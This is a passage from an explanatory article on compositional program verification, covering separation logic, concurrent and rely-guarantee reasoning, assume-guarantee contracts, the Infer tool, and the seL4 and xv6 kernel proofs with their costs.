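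O'Hearn compares this with a contract in the older style, whose postcondition is that no node reachable from p is still allocated. That contract is true but too weak to use, because it doesn't rule out dispose(i) damaging the right subtree, and the proof therefore gets stuck at dispose(j). To fix it, he has to add that every allocated node not reachable from p keeps its contents and every unallocated cell stays unallocated.

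### Why the frame rule is sound

A triple in separation logic guarantees everything a triple in Hoare logic does, and also that C, started in a state satisfying P, never accesses a cell outside its heap. Such an access is called a memory fault.

This extra promise protects the rest of memory. Suppose we know only that {10 ↦ −} C {10 ↦ 25} is valid. O'Hearn's primer argues that C can't change cell 11. To change it, C would have to access it. But the triple also covers the heap containing only cell 10, where that access would fault, contradicting the triple.

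Yang and O'Hearn (2002), in *A Semantic Basis for Local Reasoning*, proved the frame rule sound. The argument needs two facts about how commands behave, which Calcagno, O'Hearn and Yang, in *Local Action and Abstract Separation Logic*, call safety monotonicity and the frame property. Safety monotonicity means that if C runs without a fault on some heap, it also runs without a fault on any larger heap. The frame property means that if C is safe on a small heap, any result it produces on a larger one is a result it could have produced on the small one, with the additional cells unchanged. Given these, the proof is short:

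1. Take a heap satisfying P * R and divide it into a part h₀ satisfying P and a part h₁ satisfying R.
2. Since {P} C {Q} is valid, C is safe on h₀. By safety monotonicity it is safe on the whole heap.
3. If C finishes, the frame property says that the final heap consists of some h₀′ that C could have produced from h₀, together with h₁ unchanged.
4. Q holds of h₀′ because the triple is valid. R still holds of h₁, because neither the cells of h₁ nor the variables in R have changed.
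5. The final heap therefore satisfies Q * R.

Calcagno and colleagues state that the frame rule is sound exactly when both properties hold. Their example is a command C that sets every allocated cell to 0. On a heap with one cell, it satisfies {x ↦ 2} C {x ↦ 0}. Adding the frame y ↦ 2 would yield the conclusion that y still points to 2, which is false because C sets that cell to 0 too. Programs in C or Java normally can't do this, because they reach a cell only through its address.

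They also show that the frame rule applies beyond computer memory. The states can be anything with a suitable way of combining two separate pieces into one, such as the tokens in certain models of concurrent processes, provided every basic operation is local in the same sense. A frame rule for another kind of system would need both a notion of separate pieces and evidence that its operations respect them.

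### When sharing is deliberate

The frame rule helps most when structures don't overlap. Reynolds illustrates the problem of overlap with a procedure that copies a tree and also works correctly when the left and right branches share some nodes. Describing such an input requires joining the two branches with an ordinary "and", because a star would forbid the sharing, and the frame rule then no longer applies to the first recursive call. The contract guarantees that the structure the call copies still represents the same expression afterwards, but this would permit the call to rearrange shared cells in a way that preserves the left branch and corrupts the right one. Reynolds fixes this with a stronger contract, which guarantees that any property the heap had before the call still holds of the original cells after it.

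O'Hearn's primer acknowledges that proofs can become complicated for graph algorithms with a lot of sharing and for threads that interact in complex ways. O'Hearn does not expect any formalism to make a hard-to-understand program easy to prove correct.

### Threads and locks

Threads are parts of a program that run at the same time and may use the same memory. Their steps can interleave in many orders. Two threads of ten steps each have 184,756 possible interleavings, so checking every order soon becomes as hopeless as checking every path. If the threads use separate memory, the order makes no difference, and separation logic has a rule that exploits this. With C1 || C2 for running two commands in parallel, it is:

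from {P1} C1 {Q1} and {P2} C2 {Q2} infer {P1 * P2} C1 || C2 {Q1 * Q2}.

*Concurrency & Local Reasoning*, a page from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS), explains that neither thread may modify variables that the other mentions. The two calls in the tree example meet these conditions, so dispose(i) and dispose(j) could run in parallel under the contract we already have. If two threads both try to write to x, each needs x ↦ − in its precondition, and x ↦ − * x ↦ − is false, so no proof exists. The tutorial *Concurrent Separation Logic* makes the same point with mergesort, which sorts two halves of an array in parallel and then merges them. The ordinary contract for sorting a segment is enough, whereas rely-guarantee reasoning, an older method covered in the next section, would add clauses stating that each thread stays inside its own segment.

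Threads that share nothing can't cooperate, so O'Hearn extended the rule to locks, which only one thread can hold at a time. In concurrent separation logic, every lock has an invariant I, an assertion describing the memory that the lock protects. Acquiring the lock has the contract {emp} acquire {I}, so the thread gains that memory and can assume I holds. To release the lock, the thread must make I true again and give up the memory, as the contract {I} release {emp} requires. Between the two, a proof can treat the protected memory as belonging to that thread alone.

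The invariant also allows one thread to pass memory to another. O'Hearn's review article *Separation Logic* (2019) describes a buffer with room for one pointer. One thread allocates a cell and puts its address into the buffer, and another takes the address out and frees the cell. The contracts are {x ↦ −} put(x) {emp} and {emp} y := get() {y ↦ −}. Both are provable if a lock protects the buffer with the invariant "either the buffer is full and its pointer c satisfies c ↦ −, or it is empty and emp holds". To put x in, a thread acquires the lock while the buffer is empty, sets c to x and marks the buffer full. The invariant now requires c ↦ −, so the thread gives up its cell when it releases the lock. To take the pointer out, the second thread acquires the lock while the buffer is full, copies c to y and marks the buffer empty. The invariant then requires only emp, so this thread keeps the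 cell.

After put(x), the first thread's assertion is emp, although the cell still exists. O'Hearn concluded that an assertion is best read as a statement of ownership, meaning the right to access a cell. Under this reading, emp means that the thread owns nothing. If the first thread then wrote to x, the proof would fail, as it should, because the second thread might already have freed the cell.

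This transfer of ownership made the logic hard to prove sound. O'Hearn tried during 2001 and 2002 without success, then turned to Stephen Brookes, who completed a proof in 2004 with important input from Reynolds. Brookes and O'Hearn shared the 2016 Gödel Prize for this work.

One difficulty is that a lock's invariant may not determine which memory it describes. Suppose a thread owns x ↦ − * y ↦ − and releases a lock whose invariant is "x ↦ − or y ↦ −". One proof can give up x's cell and conclude y ↦ −, and another can give up y's cell and conclude x ↦ −. Hoare logic's conjunction rule combines two proofs about the same command by joining their postconditions with "and". Here the combined postcondition would describe a heap whose only cell is at both x and y, which is impossible because x ≠ y. The logic would then prove a falsehood about a program that runs normally. The classical version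 therefore requires precise invariants, meaning that any heap has at most one part that satisfies them. *Precision and the Conjunction Rule in Concurrent Separation Logic* (2011) proves that the logic is also sound with imprecise invariants, but without the conjunction rule.

Later logics handle threads that interfere more closely, for example by updating the same cell without a lock. Iris is one of the most general, with a single model that can be adapted to different kinds of shared resource. The course notes *Separation Logic (theory)* explain that Iris changes the basic assertions so that x ↦ v may also hold of a heap with additional cells, which lets a proof stop tracking memory it no longer needs. This suits languages that reclaim unused memory automatically, but a postcondition of emp no longer shows that the program has freed everything.

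### Ownership in Rust

The programming language Rust has ownership built in. Each value has one owner, and at any moment a program may have either a single reference that can change the value or any number that can only read it. The compiler enforces these rules in ordinary code. According to O'Hearn's 2019 article, researchers used Iris to provide a foundation for Rust's type system, and ownership transfer is one of the central ideas in both.

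If a Rust procedure receives two references through which it may write, they can't be aliases, because the compiler rejects any call that passes the same variable for both. Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, can therefore assume that a write through one reference leaves the value behind the other unchanged, and the programmer doesn't have to state or prove it. The programmer still writes preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants. Rust also has raw pointers, which the compiler doesn't check for aliasing. To use them in Verus, the programmer passes along a permission, a value that exists only for the proof and serves the same purpose as x ↦ v.

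### Finding the contract automatically

Everything so far assumes that somebody has written the contracts. Smallfoot, the first verification tool based on separation logic, needed a precondition and postcondition for each procedure and an invariant for each loop and lock, but it inferred frames automatically. At each call, it took the current assertion P and the callee's precondition Q and searched for a leftover assertion F such that P implies Q * F.

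Bi-abduction also looks for what is missing. Given P and Q, the task is to find A and F such that

P * A implies Q * F.

F is the frame, the part of P that the callee doesn't need. A is the anti-frame, the memory that the callee needs and P lacks. The name "bi-abduction" comes from abduction, the philosopher Charles Peirce's term for inferring a hypothesis that would explain what we observe.

Take a procedure that calls swap(x, y) at a point where the analysis knows only x ↦ 3 * z ↦ 5. The precondition of swap is x ↦ a * y ↦ b, so the question is which A and F satisfy

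x ↦ 3 * z ↦ 5 * A implies x ↦ a * y ↦ b * F.

With a = 3, one answer is A = y ↦ b and F = z ↦ 5. The tool adds y ↦ b to the precondition of the calling procedure, because that memory must have existed before the call. It then applies swap's postcondition and adds the frame F back, which gives x ↦ b * y ↦ 3 * z ↦ 5. The tool can build a precondition and a postcondition for an unannotated procedure by starting from emp and repeating this for every command. O'Hearn's 2019 article does this for the two commands [x] := y and [y] := x. The tool infers x ↦ − at the first command and y ↦ − at the second, and ends with the triple {x ↦ − * y ↦ −} [x] := y; [y] := x {x ↦ y * y ↦ x}.

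More than one A can work. In the swap example, y might be the same address as z. Then A could be "y = z and emp", with nothing left over, since z ↦ 5 already supplies the cell. A tool that chooses A = y ↦ b gets a correct contract, but one that doesn't cover callers for whom y and z are aliases. A = "false" also satisfies the definition, because a false assumption implies anything, but no caller can meet it. A tool therefore needs a way to prefer assumptions that callers can meet.

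Loops need another technique, because running a loop on assertions may never end. O'Hearn's primer works through a loop that keeps adding elements to the front of a list. The list is empty when the analysis first reaches the loop body, has one element after one pass, and has two after two passes. The analysis then replaces "two elements" with "a non-empty list of some length". Adding another element still gives a non-empty list, so the assertion has stopped changing and is a loop invariant. The replacement discards the length, so the analysis can't prove properties that depend on it.

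### Infer at Facebook

In 2008 the best result for such tools came from SpaceInvader, a research tool that verified pointer safety in Linux and Windows device drivers of up to 10,000 lines by exploring each program from its entry point. Cristiano Calcagno asked that year what prevented them from handling millions of lines, and O'Hearn answered that a human had to supply the preconditions. Calcagno, Dino Distefano, O'Hearn and Yang then developed bi-abduction and ran their analysis on programs of hundreds of thousands of lines and on a three-million-line part of Linux. Calcagno, Distefano and O'Hearn founded Monoidics in 2009 to sell Infer, a tool based on the technique. Facebook bought the company in 2013.

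O'Hearn's 2019 article, written while he worked at Facebook, describes how the company used Infer. Programmers there changed a codebase of millions of lines thousands of times a day, and Infer analysed each change and commented on it during code review. Each month it caught thousands of bugs before the code reached products that more than a billion people used daily. Mozilla, Spotify and Amazon Web Services used it too. O'Hearn considered analysing a change separately even more important than handling large programs, since even an analysis whose running time grew only linearly with program size would usually have been too slow to repeat for every change. Infer can analyse changes separately because it computes a procedure's contract without knowing its callers.

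Infer's automation covers only certain kinds of error, such as unsafe use of memory, and a warning means that a proof failed, which may or may not reflect a real bug. Because Infer derives its contracts from the code, they describe what the code needs to run safely, not what it is meant to do. O'Hearn's primer illustrates this with a procedure that copies a tree. A contract of the kind these tools handle is {tree(p)} q := copy(p) {tree(p) * tree(q)}, which guarantees that the result is a separate tree. A procedure that swaps left and right branches as it copies also meets this contract. To exclude it, someone has to write a stronger contract, saying that both trees represent the same mathematical tree τ, and then prove that copy meets it.

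## What happens when two parts each depend on the other?

A proof about a procedure call can check the precondition when the call begins and the postcondition when it returns, because the caller waits in between. Threads, chips on a circuit board and servers exchanging messages have no such points at which to check a contract, because they run at the same time and influence one another throughout. Concurrent separation logic handles threads by dividing memory between them, but some parts are designed to react to each other.

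In *Composing Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport (1993) describe a register through which one part passes values to another. If reading and writing each take several steps, the reader can read a half-written register and get an arbitrary value. The reader works properly only if the writer follows a protocol for taking turns. A precondition can't express this requirement, because the writer has to follow the protocol for as long as the system runs.

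### Assume-guarantee triples

The environment of a part is everything it interacts with. In the mid-1980s Amir Pnueli wrote contracts for interacting parts as triples:

⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩

The assume-guarantee triple ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ means that whenever component M is part of a system that satisfies A, the system also satisfies G. It looks like a Hoare triple, but A and G describe whole runs rather than single states. For example, A could be "nobody closes a file before opening it."

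Păsăreanu, in *Automated Compositional Verification*, a set of lecture slides, uses a small example with two processes:

- Input repeats three actions for ever: in, send, ack. It takes in an item, sends it on, and waits for an acknowledgement.
- Output repeats send, out, ack. It receives the item, puts it out, and acknowledges it.

The two processes perform send and ack jointly, so neither can do these alone. The desired property, Order, is that in and out alternate, starting with in. Input doesn't guarantee Order in every environment, since a different partner might perform out before anything has come in. It does so under the assumption A that out happens exactly once between each send and the next ack, and at no other time. Output satisfies A whatever Input does. The basic assume-guarantee rule combines these two facts:

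from ⟨A⟩ M1 ⟨G⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M2 ⟨A⟩ infer ⟨true⟩ M1 || M2 ⟨G⟩.

The rule is sound because every run of the combined system is a run of both M1 and M2. The run satisfies A because it is a run of M2, and any run of M1 that satisfies A also satisfies G. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010), in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods*, point out that the rule closely resembles Hoare's sequencing rule. A has the role of the assertion R that links two commands, even though M1 and M2 may exchange messages in both directions.

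The benefit is similar to that of procedure contracts. A model checker is a program that verifies a property by exploring every state a system can reach. Ten processes with ten states each can have up to ten billion combined states. If A is simple, the model checker can examine M1 together with A, then M2 separately, without building the combined system of M1 and M2.

### When the assumptions form a circle

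Often M2 satisfies A only if M1 behaves well too. It is tempting to let each part assume what the other guarantees:

from ⟨G2⟩ M1 ⟨G1⟩ and ⟨G1⟩ M2 ⟨G2⟩ infer ⟨true⟩ M1 || M2 ⟨G1 and G2⟩.

This rule is unsound. Suppose M1 keeps x equal to y at every moment, and M2 keeps y equal to x. Let G1 be "x is always 0" and G2 be "y is always 0". If y is always 0, so is x, and if x is always 0, so is y, so both premises are true. But both parts also allow x and y to be 1 at every moment, which makes the conclusion false. The premises imply only that G1 and G2 are either both true or both false.

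The conclusion holds if we add a delay and a starting value. Both variables start at 0, and at each step M1 sets x to the value y had one step earlier, while M2 sets y to the value x had one step earlier. If either variable were ever nonzero, there would be a first step at which this happened. It couldn't be the start, because both variables start at 0. It couldn't be a later step either, because both variables would have been 0 one step earlier, and each part only copies the other's previous value. So both variables are always 0.

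The argument is similar to the one for recursive procedures, with steps of time in place of nested calls. The contract is read slightly differently, to mean that if A has held up to step n, then G holds up to step n + 1. At the start, G must hold without any assumption. M1 and M2 can then each break their guarantee only after the other has, so neither can be the first to do so.

Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy proved a theorem of this kind in 1981 for processes that communicate by messages. Abadi and Lamport knew of no earlier one when they wrote *Conjoining Specifications* (1995). A follow-up paper, *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples* (Misra, Chandy and Smith, 1982), uses induction on the number of messages sent, which provides the necessary order without a clock.

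A sound circular rule may fail to prove a true property unless the property is strengthened. Namjoshi and Trefler describe two programs that juggle four tokens, two each. At every step, each program's left hand takes the token from the other program's right hand, and its own right hand takes the token from its own left. All four hands start full, so they stay full. Yet a circular rule used in practice can't prove that both left hands are always full if that is all the programs may assume. The first program's left hand depends on the second program's right hand, which the assumption doesn't cover. If the property also covers the right hands, the induction works. A true loop invariant may likewise need strengthening before induction can prove it.

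Namjoshi and Trefler also showed how to convert a proof by their own circular rule into one by the basic rule, and vice versa. A circular proof is therefore mainly a convenience for designers who think of two parts as relying on each other. Removing the circularity makes A more complicated, because A then has to encode the step-by-step dependence.

### Why "eventually" breaks the argument

In an example from Abadi and Lamport's 1995 paper, the variables c and d both start at 0. One process repeatedly executes c := d, and the other repeatedly executes d := c. Each process guarantees that its variable is always 0 if the other's is, so by the argument above both stay at 0. The paper then replaces "is always 0" with "eventually equals 1". Each process still meets its contract, because if the other's variable becomes 1 and stays there, its own will become 1 too. But when the two run together,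 both variables stay at 0 forever.

The induction doesn't work here because a process that hasn't yet set its variable to 1 might still do so, which means the guarantee doesn't become false at any particular step. The guarantee is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, so any violation occurs at a definite step.

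Partial correctness is a safety property because it only rules out finishing with a wrong answer. Termination is a liveness property, so Misra and colleagues proved liveness in networks of processes with techniques similar to those used in termination proofs.

Abadi and Lamport's theorem requires the assumptions to be safety properties, but the guarantees may include liveness. Without liveness, specifications would be of little use, because a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. For a system with no outside environment, the theorem has, in outline, two conditions. Each part must keep its guarantee for at least one step longer than its assumption holds, and the safety portions of all the guarantees together must imply every part's assumption. If both hold, the system satisfies all the guarantees.

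A program for the greatest common divisor shows how this divides a proof. One process repeatedly replaces a with a − b if a > b, and the other replaces b with b − a if b > a. Starting from 12 and 8, a becomes 4, then b becomes 4, and both stay there. Suppose a programmer splits the first process into smaller steps, so that it copies b into a private variable and subtracts the copy later. This could go wrong if b changed in between, but it is correct under the assumption that b doesn't change while a > b. The second process guarantees this, since it changes b only when b > a. If it is split the same way, it needs the matching assumption that a doesn't change while b > a. The proof for each detailed process uses one simple fact about the other, so nobody has to reason about both detailed versions at once.

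### Rely and guarantee conditions

Threads that share memory interfere through individual writes, not messages. Jones, in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs*, extended Hoare-style specifications to this case in 1983. To the precondition P and postcondition Q he added a rely condition R and a guarantee condition G, which we can write as

{P, R} C {G, Q}.

*Generalised rely-guarantee concurrency* (Hayes, 2016) defines a rely condition as the assumption that the environment performs only atomic steps satisfying a relation R, and a guarantee as the commitment that every atomic step of the program satisfies a relation G. Both relate the state before a step to the state after it, and an atomic step is one that no other thread can interrupt. If each thread's guarantee implies the other's rely condition, running the two threads in parallel establishes both postconditions.

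Jones (2016), in *Reasoning about Interference (or lack thereof)*, illustrates this with a sieve for prime numbers. Suppose a shared set s starts with the numbers from 2 to 10. One thread removes the larger multiples of 2, namely 4, 6, 8 and 10, while another removes the larger multiples of 3, namely 6 and 9. Their contracts have the same form:

- Rely: no other thread adds a number to s.
- Guarantee: this thread adds nothing to s, and removes only composite numbers.
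- Postcondition: s contains none of this thread's multiples.

Each thread's guarantee implies the other's rely condition. Without the rely condition, we could not prove the first thread's postcondition, because another thread might put 4 back after the first had removed it. When both finish, the postconditions imply that 4, 6, 8, 9 and 10 are gone, and the guarantees imply that no prime has been removed, so 2, 3, 5 and 7 remain. It doesn't matter which thread removes 6.

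In such a proof, a thread may use an assertion about shared memory only if no step that R permits can make it false. For example, it may use "4 is not in s" but not "6 is in s", because the other thread may remove 6 at any time. Hoare's rule for loops lets a proof assume that the loop's condition is false when the loop ends, but another thread may have made it true again by then. *Reasoning about concurrent loops and recursion with rely-guarantee rules* (Hayes, Meinicke and Jones, 2025) gives machine-checked rules for while loops and recursive programs that allow for interference.

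A rely condition replaces all the possible interleavings with one relation, which loses precision. Suppose two threads each add 1, in a single atomic step, to a counter that starts at 0. The counter always ends at 2. If each thread's rely condition specifies only that the other thread's steps add 1, it leaves open how many such steps occur, so the proof can establish only that the counter ends at 1 or more. Proving the exact value requires extra bookkeeping about which threads have already added. Someone also has to write the relation. The checker in *Thread-Modular Verification For Shared-Memory Programs* (Flanagan, Freund and Qadeer, 2001) avoids considering all interleavings, but depends on the programmer to supply the environment assumption.

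### Contracts as pairs

If we treat a contract as an object separate from the part it describes, we can calculate with it before anyone builds that part. Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, define a contract as a pair (A, G) of assumptions and guarantees. An implementation satisfies the contract if it satisfies A → G, and an environment is acceptable if it satisfies A.

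A contract (A, G) refines another contract (A′, G′) if

A′ implies A, and (G or not A) implies (G′ or not A′).

Like a behavioural subtype, the refined contract assumes no more than the original and guarantees at least as much. The "or not A" is there because the guarantee only has to hold where the assumption A holds.

A simplified version of their example, an emergency-braking system, has two parts. A supervisor assumes that the distance d to an obstacle is between 0 and 30 metres, and guarantees a speed command u = d/10 in metres per second. The vehicle assumes that u is between 0 and 6, and guarantees that its next speed is within 0.5 of u. A new vehicle that accepts commands up to 8 and stays within 0.3 refines the old contract, so it can replace the old vehicle in any system. A vehicle that accepts only commands up to 3 doesn't refine the old contract, though it would still work with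 this supervisor, which never sends more than 3.

Composition gives the contract of the two parts together. Its guarantee is that both parts keep their contracts. Its assumption is

(A and A′) or (A and not G) or (A′ and not G′).

The last two cases cover a part that breaks its guarantee even though its assumption holds, which a correct part never does. Whenever d is between 0 and 30, either the supervisor keeps its guarantee, so u is between 0 and 3 and the vehicle's assumption holds, or the second case applies. The composed system therefore doesn't need the vehicle's assumption about u. It assumes only that d is between 0 and 30, and guarantees a next speed within 0.5 of d/10. Removing internal variables like u is the hard computation when A and G are statements about time, and Narter and colleagues accept approximate but sound results to do it.

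A third operation, the quotient, gives the contract for a missing part. Suppose the car's next speed must be at most d − 1 to keep it at least a metre from the obstacle over the following second. The vehicle may exceed its commanded speed u by 0.5, so a supervisor is safe if it keeps u at or below d − 1.5.

### Computing the assumption

A model checker can also compute what M1 needs from its partner, called the weakest assumption for M1 and G. An environment satisfies this assumption exactly when M1 together with that environment satisfies G, so any stronger assumption rules out environments that would have worked.

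For Input and Order, Păsăreanu's method runs Input alongside a monitor that enters an error state when in and out fail to alternate. The environment can't observe or prevent in, so any state from which in leads directly to an error state also counts as an error state. For example, after in, send, ack, Input may take in a second item before any out has happened. After in and send, the environment must therefore not perform ack until out has happened. The assumption permits every sequence of send, out and ack that avoids the error states. It has four states, one of which covers sequences that Input makes impossible, such as two sends in a row.

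This construction can produce a larger assumption than the proof needs. In 2003 Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu instead used L*, Dana Angluin's algorithm for learning an unknown state machine through queries. They used the model checker to answer two kinds of query: whether Input can violate Order while its environment performs a given sequence of actions, and whether a proposed assumption satisfies both premises of the basic rule.

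1. L* asks about the empty sequence and about send, out and ack on their own. Only out is unsafe, because nothing has come in yet. An initial ack is safe because Input won't take part in it.
2. The simplest machine that fits these answers, A1, has one state. It always allows send and ack, and never allows out.
3. The model checker tests ⟨A1⟩ Input ⟨Order⟩ and finds a violation: in, send, ack, in. The environment's share of it is send, ack, so the assumption has to exclude that sequence.
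4. An ack is safe at the start but unsafe after send, so the two situations need different states. L* asks more questions to fill in its table:

| Environment's actions so far | Safe? | Still safe if ack comes next? |
|---|---|---|
| none | yes | yes |
| ack | yes | yes |
| send | yes | no |
| out | no | no |
| send, out | yes | yes |
| send, send | yes | yes |

5. Rows with the same answers become one state. The new machine, A2, has two states apart from the error. In the first it allows ack, which changes nothing, and send, which leads to the second. In the second it allows out or send, and both lead back to the first.
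6. The model checker confirms ⟨A2⟩ Input ⟨Order⟩. It then confirms ⟨true⟩ Output ⟨A2⟩, since Output only ever performs send, out, ack. By the basic rule, Order holds for the two processes together.

If the last check had failed, the model checker would have returned a sequence that Output can perform and A2 forbids. Another check would then determine whether Input can violate Order under that sequence. If it can, the system has a real bug. Otherwise A2 is too strict, and L* has to allow the sequence and continue. Each new candidate has more states than the one before, and none can have more than the weakest assumption, so the process always ends. Here it stops at two states instead of four.

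### How often does it save anything?

Păsăreanu reports a clear success on a model of the resource arbiter of NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers, which prevents conflicting activities such as driving while taking a picture. The method handled more than five users of the arbiter, whereas checking the whole system at once ran out of memory. But she cautions that learning an assumption can take much more time than a direct check and only sometimes saves a lot of memory.

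Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008), in *Breaking up is hard to do*, tested this systematically. For a set of systems and properties, they tried every way of dividing each system in two, using two different verifiers. They then increased the number of repeated tasks to see how far each approach could go. Decomposition could verify larger systems than a whole-system check in only a few cases, and those systems were only a few sizes larger. They called the results discouraging, and a poor choice of split can't be the reason, since they tried every two-way split.

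A likely reason is that decomposition saves work only if A is much simpler than the part it stands for. If the correctness of M1 depends on most of what M2 does, then A is nearly as complicated as M2, and the model checker has to construct A as well. Abadi and Lamport similarly said that their theorems help only with proofs that people can decompose under simple assumptions. In *You assume, we guarantee*, Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998) had hoped to solve large verification problems quickly, but found that success depended critically on constructing suitable abstractions of the other parts. The 2008 study automated that construction, so it measured what decomposition achieves without a person who knows why the system works.

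### Local invariants for distributed protocols

In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Dardik and Kang (2025) had people write the assumptions and a tool look for the proofs. They studied distributed protocols, which let several computers reach agreement over an unreliable network. These protocols must work for any number of computers, so a model checker can't explore every state. The usual proof needs an inductive invariant, which is an assertion that holds at the start, is preserved by every step of the system, and implies the desired property. It is like a loop invariant with the whole system as the loop body. Because every step of every part must preserve it, it tends to be large and hard to find. Dardik and Kang instead give each part a contract, and the tool looks for a local invariant that only that part's steps must preserve, under its assumption.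 Together, the local invariants form an inductive invariant for the whole system.

Their first protocol, Two Phase Commit, decides whether a database transaction goes ahead. Each participant tells a coordinator when it is prepared, and the coordinator then tells everyone to commit or abort. No participant may commit if another aborts. Dardik and Kang divided the protocol into the coordinator, the network and the participants. The coordinator guarantees that it sends a commit message only after every participant has reported that it is prepared, and that it never sends both commit and abort messages. The network assumes this and guarantees a matching property for the messages it delivers, which the participants assume. The chain isn't circular, so the basic rule is enough.

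An automatic tool, Endive, found an invariant for the whole protocol in 34.82 seconds. For the three parts, it took 6.13, 30.43 and 15.44 seconds. Run in parallel, these searches take 30.43 seconds, about an eighth less than the direct search. Run one after another, they take 52 seconds, which is slower.

The second protocol, a version of the Raft consensus protocol that runs at the database company MongoDB, keeps identical logs on several servers. Endive failed on the whole protocol, and also on two of its three parts. Dardik and Kang constructed the missing invariants by hand and had a proof checker verify everything:

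| | Proof steps | Did Endive find the invariant? |
|---|---|---|
| Whole protocol | 1,686 | no |
| Committed entries | 61 | yes, in 19.80 seconds |
| Log | 123 | no |
| Elections and terms | 188 | no |

The three local proofs total 372 steps, less than a quarter of the length of the global proof. The same two people wrote all the proofs, so some of the difference may come from how they wrote them, but a factor of four is hard to attribute to style alone. The global invariant also includes the fact that each term has at most one leader, but it doesn't show which part is responsible for this. In one of the contracts, the election part guarantees it and the log part assumes it. An engineer could therefore design a new election scheme and keep the proof about the log, provided that the new scheme still meets that contract. Dardik and Kang chose the parts and wrote all the contracts by hand, and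 they describe automating the contracts as a significant research problem in its own right.

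## How large are the systems verified this way, and what does it cost?

Operating-system kernels have been the main test of whether these methods scale. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware, and every other program depends on it. Its procedures share large, interlinked data structures and must handle almost any behavior from programs and devices.

### The seL4 proof

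seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that provides only a few essential services and leaves the rest, such as file storage, to ordinary programs. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that its C code behaves as a formal specification allows. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, puts the kernel at 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covers 7,500 of the lines of C, and leaves out the assembly code and the code that starts the kernel up. It runs to 200,000 lines in Isabelle, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language.

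The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel: an abstract specification of 4,900 lines that describes what each kernel call does, an executable specification of 13,000 lines that describes how, and the C code. For example, the abstract specification lets the scheduler, which decides which thread runs next, pick any ready thread. The executable specification makes it search a set of queues in order of priority, and the C code implements that search. The team proved that every step of the C code matches a step the executable specification allows, and that every step of the executable specification matches one the abstract specification allows. Anyone who builds on seL4 can therefore reason from the abstract specification alone, as a caller reasons from a contract.

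Published figures for the cost range from 11 to 25 person-years because they count different things:

| Person-years | What the figure counts |
|---|---|
| 11 | The proof work specific to seL4 |
| 20 | The same, plus 9 for proof tools, libraries and formal models of the languages |
| 22 | The same, plus 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel |
| 25 | Trustworthy Systems' total for design, documentation, implementation and verification |

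Once the tools existed, the team expected that a similar kernel would take eight person-years in all, six of them for the proof.

### Invariants that cut across procedures

Most of the work specific to seL4 went into invariants. Connecting the abstract specification to the executable one took eight of the eleven person-years, and the team spent about 80% of that on invariants. Connecting the executable specification to the C code took less than three person-years, because it needed few new invariants.

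These invariants are conditions on the state of the whole kernel that hold before and after every kernel call. The team proved more than 150. Some are simple, such as the requirement that no two objects overlap in memory. The hardest relate distant parts of memory. seL4 controls access through capabilities, tokens that give their holder the right to use a particular kernel object. One invariant is that if a capability for replying to a thread exists anywhere, that thread must be waiting for a reply. A procedure can break this by creating a capability in the wrong place or by waking a thread at the wrong time.

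He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, give a typical theorem from the seL4 proof. It concerns an operation that exchanges two capabilities, and in simplified form it reads:

{no dangling references, and both capabilities are valid in their new places} cap_swap {no dangling references}

A dangling reference points to an object that no longer exists. The operation changes only two places in memory, but its contract must include a condition on all of memory because other procedures rely on that condition. Every kernel operation must therefore be proved to preserve every invariant, so adding an operation or an invariant requires a new set of proofs.

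When the developers added a kernel call that runs a short sequence of existing calls, updating the proof took less than a person-week. Adding reply capabilities, which the kernel creates during a message and deletes after one use, changed less than 5% of the code, but updating the proof took about a person-year. Creating and deleting capabilities in the middle of other operations had broken properties that much of the proof depended on.

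### xv6 in 102 days

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026), two researchers at MIT verified xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel whose developers had not designed it for verification. xv6 has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, fewer than seL4, but unlike seL4 it includes a file system and a disk driver. It also runs on several processor cores at once, whereas the original seL4 proof covered a single core.

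The proof has about 1.6 million lines in Rocq, another proof assistant. Tools generated 331,166 of them, and AI agents running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, wrote the other 1,266,274. The project took 102 days, including the time to build its verification framework. The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, excluding rent for several large computers.

The theorem is about the compiled kernel, a file of 8,725 machine instructions, running on a formal model of a RISC-V processor. Unlike the 2009 seL4 proof, the proof therefore doesn't assume that the compiler is correct. The main result concerns what a user sees on the console. If the user types "echo hello world", the system can answer only with "hello world" or one of a few listed errors, such as a failure to start a program when memory runs out. This holds for every interleaving of eight cores, and if the power fails at any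 moment. The result also covers several other commands, and the kernel stays safe when the user runs an unverified program.

If both researchers worked on nothing else for the 102 days, the xv6 proof took about seven person-months, compared with eleven person-years for the seL4 proof. Both researchers had verified file systems before, so a less experienced team would probably have needed longer. Kaashoek and Zeldovich prove only safety properties and rely on running xv6 to check that it responds at all, whereas the seL4 proof establishes that every kernel call finishes. The xv6 proof also doesn't cover non-interference, the property that one process can't learn another's data. The seL4 team later proved a property of this kind in 40.7 person-months, as Klein and colleagues (2014) report in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*.

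### One function, core or device at a time

The xv6 proof extends concurrent separation logic from memory cells to the processor's registers. The contract of acquire, the function that takes a lock, mentions only the registers that acquire uses, the lock, and the kernel's code. A caller that keeps a value in some other register can use the frame rule to show that the call preserves it. As in ordinary concurrent separation logic, a core that holds a lock owns the memory the lock protects, so the proof can step through the three instructions that load, increment and store a shared counter as if nothing else were running.

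Contracts at this level have no ordinary postconditions, because a processor has no built-in concept of a function that returns. It fetches one instruction after another forever, and an interrupt can send it elsewhere at any point. So the contract of acquire states that the processor can safely run on from the start of acquire, provided that it can safely run on from the return address once the caller owns the memory that the lock protects. The caller's proof must establish this condition, and it may assume that the caller owns the memory, which would ordinarily be the postcondition.

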